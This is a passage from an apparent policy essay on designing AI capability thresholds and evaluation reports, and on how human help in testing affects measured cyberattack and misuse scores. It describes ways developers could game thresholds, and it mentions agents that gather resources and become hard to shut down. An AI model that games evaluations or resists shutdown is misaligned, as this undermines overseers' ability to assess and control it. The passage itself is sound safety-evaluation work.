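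Anterola and colleagues try to prevent some of this in their proposed threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lowest level if it can complete the 32-step network attack at all within 100 million tokens, and testers must fix the scaffold and the number of trials in advance. The lower end of the confidence interval must also be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement.

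The result then depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 4% of the time has about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials and an 87% chance in fifty, so a developer hoping to stay below the threshold would have a reason to commit to ten.

Anterola and colleagues describe their scale as starting with assisted operations, but the test for its lowest level gives the model no human help. A model that could complete the attack only with a plan from a person would fall below that level.

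### Separate thresholds and named actors

A policy can set one threshold for what an adversary could get out of a model and another for what the model might do once it is in use. These match the two purposes of elicitation that *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls "human-bounding" and "generalization-bounding." With separate thresholds, the developer of the invented model would have to screen users but would not have to restrict its own agents.

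An example safety framework from METR (2025) has separate levels of this kind. Its biological weapons level concerns guidance to people who aren't experts. A model can reach its sabotage level by completing, 80% of the time, software tasks that take people more than eight hours. The model may first receive "some time and help to build required context". This allowance makes sense for a model that could read a company's code and notes, but the framework doesn't specify when an explanation of the code becomes a plan for the task.

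Separate thresholds take little more work than a single one that allows any help, since testers need an unassisted run for comparison anyway. The easiest way to game them is to count awkward results towards neither. If the model succeeds after a hint from a tester, the developer can say that the run doesn't count for autonomy because it was assisted, and doesn't count for misuse because no real attacker would have had the hint. Both statements may even be true. A rule against this could require the developer to explain in writing why a successful run counts towards neither threshold.

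Separate thresholds also leave testers to decide whose help to count when they score misuse. If they had tried only the novice's plan, the misuse score would have been 18%.

A threshold can handle both cases by specifying who is using the model. Microsoft's policy, which METR quotes in its comparison of company policies, does this for weapons, assigning higher levels to models that require less of the user. A model is at the medium level if it gives some help to someone with a relevant PhD in developing a known weapon, at the high level if it meaningfully helps someone with a science or engineering education develop and deliver one, and at the critical level if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. However, the policy's wording describes users' education but not what plans they could obtain.

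A threshold that allows for help therefore has to consider a person's money and contacts as well as their education. If an inexperienced spammer can afford to hire the former reviewer for an hour, the 60% counts for the spammer too.

This design fits the risk scenario best, but it misses any actor that nobody thought to name. It is also the most expensive to test, because each actor needs a separate test condition and sometimes a trial with hundreds of people. A developer can game it by naming a weak actor or using a poor planner to stand in for a strong one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework half marks on this point because it lists ways to bring out a model's abilities, including further training and tools, but doesn't connect them to what potential attackers could do.

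Developers can combine the last two designs by setting one autonomy threshold that excludes human-supplied steps and a separate misuse threshold for each of several types of actor. For the invented model, this would require safeguards against former reviewers and people who can pay them, but not yet against inexperienced spammers or the model itself.

### What the 50% line leaves out

The finding about inexperienced spammers is less secure than it looks, because nobody tested the novice's plan and the public scaffold together. A spammer could easily use both. If each multiplies the model's odds of success by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the combined odds are

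$$\frac{(0.15/0.85)\times(0.18/0.82)}{0.04/0.96} \approx 0.93,$$

which is a success rate of about 48%. If the plan and the scaffold mostly make up for the same weakness, the rate might be barely above 18%. The four scores can't show which is right, so testers have to run the combination.

A threshold has to state the number of attempts as well as the computing budget, because the chance of success rises with repeated attempts. With the novice's plan alone, a spammer who can make four independent attempts has a 55% chance of at least one success. With the scaffold alone, it takes five attempts to pass 50%, and with neither, it takes seventeen.

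Repeated attempts count differently for autonomy than for misuse. METR's protocol uses average success rates because its tasks are mostly routine ones that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent with a 50% chance at each of twelve consecutive tasks, and no retries, would complete them all in about one of 4,000 runs. For tasks where a single success is enough to cause harm, METR suggests giving the model perhaps ten times the budget to divide among attempts. A 50% line on single attempts could therefore be too high for misuse and lower than necessary for autonomy.

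### What an evaluation report needs to state

A reader who sees only "60% with assistance" can't apply any of the four designs except the first. For the expert's plan, a useful report would include something like this:

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the steps? | A former app reviewer, who had watched the model fail three times |
| What information did they carry? | Seven steps from public instructions, and one about how reviewers choose apps for closer examination |
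| When did people intervene? | Only before the run; nobody answered questions, corrected errors or chose among outputs |
| What did the model do unassisted? | 4% on the same tasks, with the same token budget, time limit and number of attempts |
| Could the threat actor get the same help? | The seven steps, yes; the eighth was not online, but a consultant sells similar advice |
| What do people still have to do? | Open a developer account and pass an identity check |

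The last question comes from CSIS, which lists six things a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure, including "the human interventions and physical constraints that remain". The others are the harmful outcome, what the actor already has, the bottleneck the model weakens, whether the ability also helps defenders, and how much the model increases the harm's speed, scale, reliability or concealment, or reduces the expertise it requires.

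Identifying what information the person added is more useful than counting steps or bits. Seven of the eight steps were already in the novice's plan, so it was the single sentence about reviewers that raised the score from 18% to 60%. The developer now knows which piece of advice to look out for.

Existing standards cover part of this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They ask developers to describe prompts, tools and scaffolds, state limits on time and tokens, and either report results under major variations in the test conditions or say that they tried none. They also ask what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance. A developer that also registered which actors it was considering, and how much help each was allowed, would find it harder to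 dismiss former reviewers as an unrealistic threat after seeing the 60%.

But one of their example answers shows how easily a description of elicitation can hide human help. In a list that also includes database access and calculation tools, an imaginary developer reports that it "Broke complex protocols into sequential questions". The developer doesn't say who wrote the questions or whether the questions contained hints. It also generates five answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. An attacker without the answer key could do that only by recognising the best answer. McCaslin and colleagues ask for much more detail about the human experts whose scores serve as a comparison, including their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and how long they had. The same details about whoever wrote the questions would supply most of the missing information.

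Publishing the steps of a dangerous task could cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The third party could confirm that the eighth step contains specialist knowledge without revealing that knowledge.

The report also needs to state the number of runs. With two successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%, which includes the 50% threshold. With eighteen in a hundred, it is about 11% to 27%. When the interval includes the threshold, under METR's protocol the developer either runs the tasks again or treats the model as having reached it.

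### When a safety margin can replace a test

A developer can skip the tests in which a person helps the model if it is willing to adopt the safeguards anyway, since the only risk is that they turn out to be unnecessary. Using a margin to argue that a model is below a threshold is harder, because the margin has to cover help that nobody tested.

Suppose that on five earlier models, a novice's plan never added more than 20 percentage points on these tasks. Evaluators could reasonably skip that test for a new model that scores 4% alone, since even a 30-point margin would bring it only to 34%. A fixed margin doesn't work for the expert's plan, which added 56 points for the invented model, because a margin that large would put every model over the threshold, even one that never succeeds alone. A ratio doesn't work either. The expert's plan multiplied the success rate by 15, which would predict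 a rate of 150% for a model that scores 10% alone.

A margin can therefore replace a test when a person's help has a small, fairly steady effect and the model is far below the threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, an earlier version of the framework with the sabotage level, similarly reserves numerical margins for tests that developers can calibrate with little uncertainty. It bases the size of those margins on how accurate past evaluations were. Where such calibration isn't possible, it relies on expert judgement, cautious planning and more effort to elicit the model's abilities.

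Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators would state that they believe their margin is sufficient. Ideally, someone later checks this by comparing the projected abilities with what agents achieve. After such checks on a few models, a developer would have the record it needs to set the next margin.

A margin also has to cover any gains in capability before the next test. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how much tools and elicitation will improve a model over the following three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish its weights.

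### When to test again

CSIS wants agencies that buy frontier systems to require reassessment after material changes in a model's performance. That would cover a better scaffold, but perhaps not a newly published plan for breaking down a task, which wouldn't change the model's test results. METR's draft framework has a broader list, including changes in how other software uses the model and new patterns of use. A published plan might count as a new pattern of use, but only once people started following it.

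If someone releases a better scaffold, the developer should repeat the unassisted test first, because its result matters under all four designs and it needs few people. If the score rises from, say, 15% to 30%, it is still below the line, but the novice's plan might add enough to cross it, so the developer should then test the new scaffold and the plan together.

The developer may not need any new runs when someone publishes a plan. If the former reviewer posts the eighth step online, the developer already knows that the model succeeds 60% of the time with it, and only has to count that result for the inexperienced spammer instead of the former reviewer, because the spammer can paste the plan into the model as easily as the tester did. The developer would need a new test if the plan differed from the one it had tried, or if following it took judgement the spammer lacks. This is a practical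 reason to record every assisted result, even one that doesn't count towards any threshold at the time.

Lower prices can also raise the chance of success. If the cost of running the model falls by three quarters, a spammer who could afford one attempt can afford four, and the chance that at least one succeeds with the novice's plan rises from 18% to 55%. Another company can also raise the chance of success by releasing a model that writes better plans.

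Repeating the full tests after every such change would be impractical. The EU's code of practice, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release. The developer in the example could run twenty tasks a month with the most popular scaffolds, search for new plans at the same time, and repeat the full tests if the tasks or the search turned up something important. With twenty tasks, the developer would notice a jump from 15% to 60% but could easily miss a rise to 25%.
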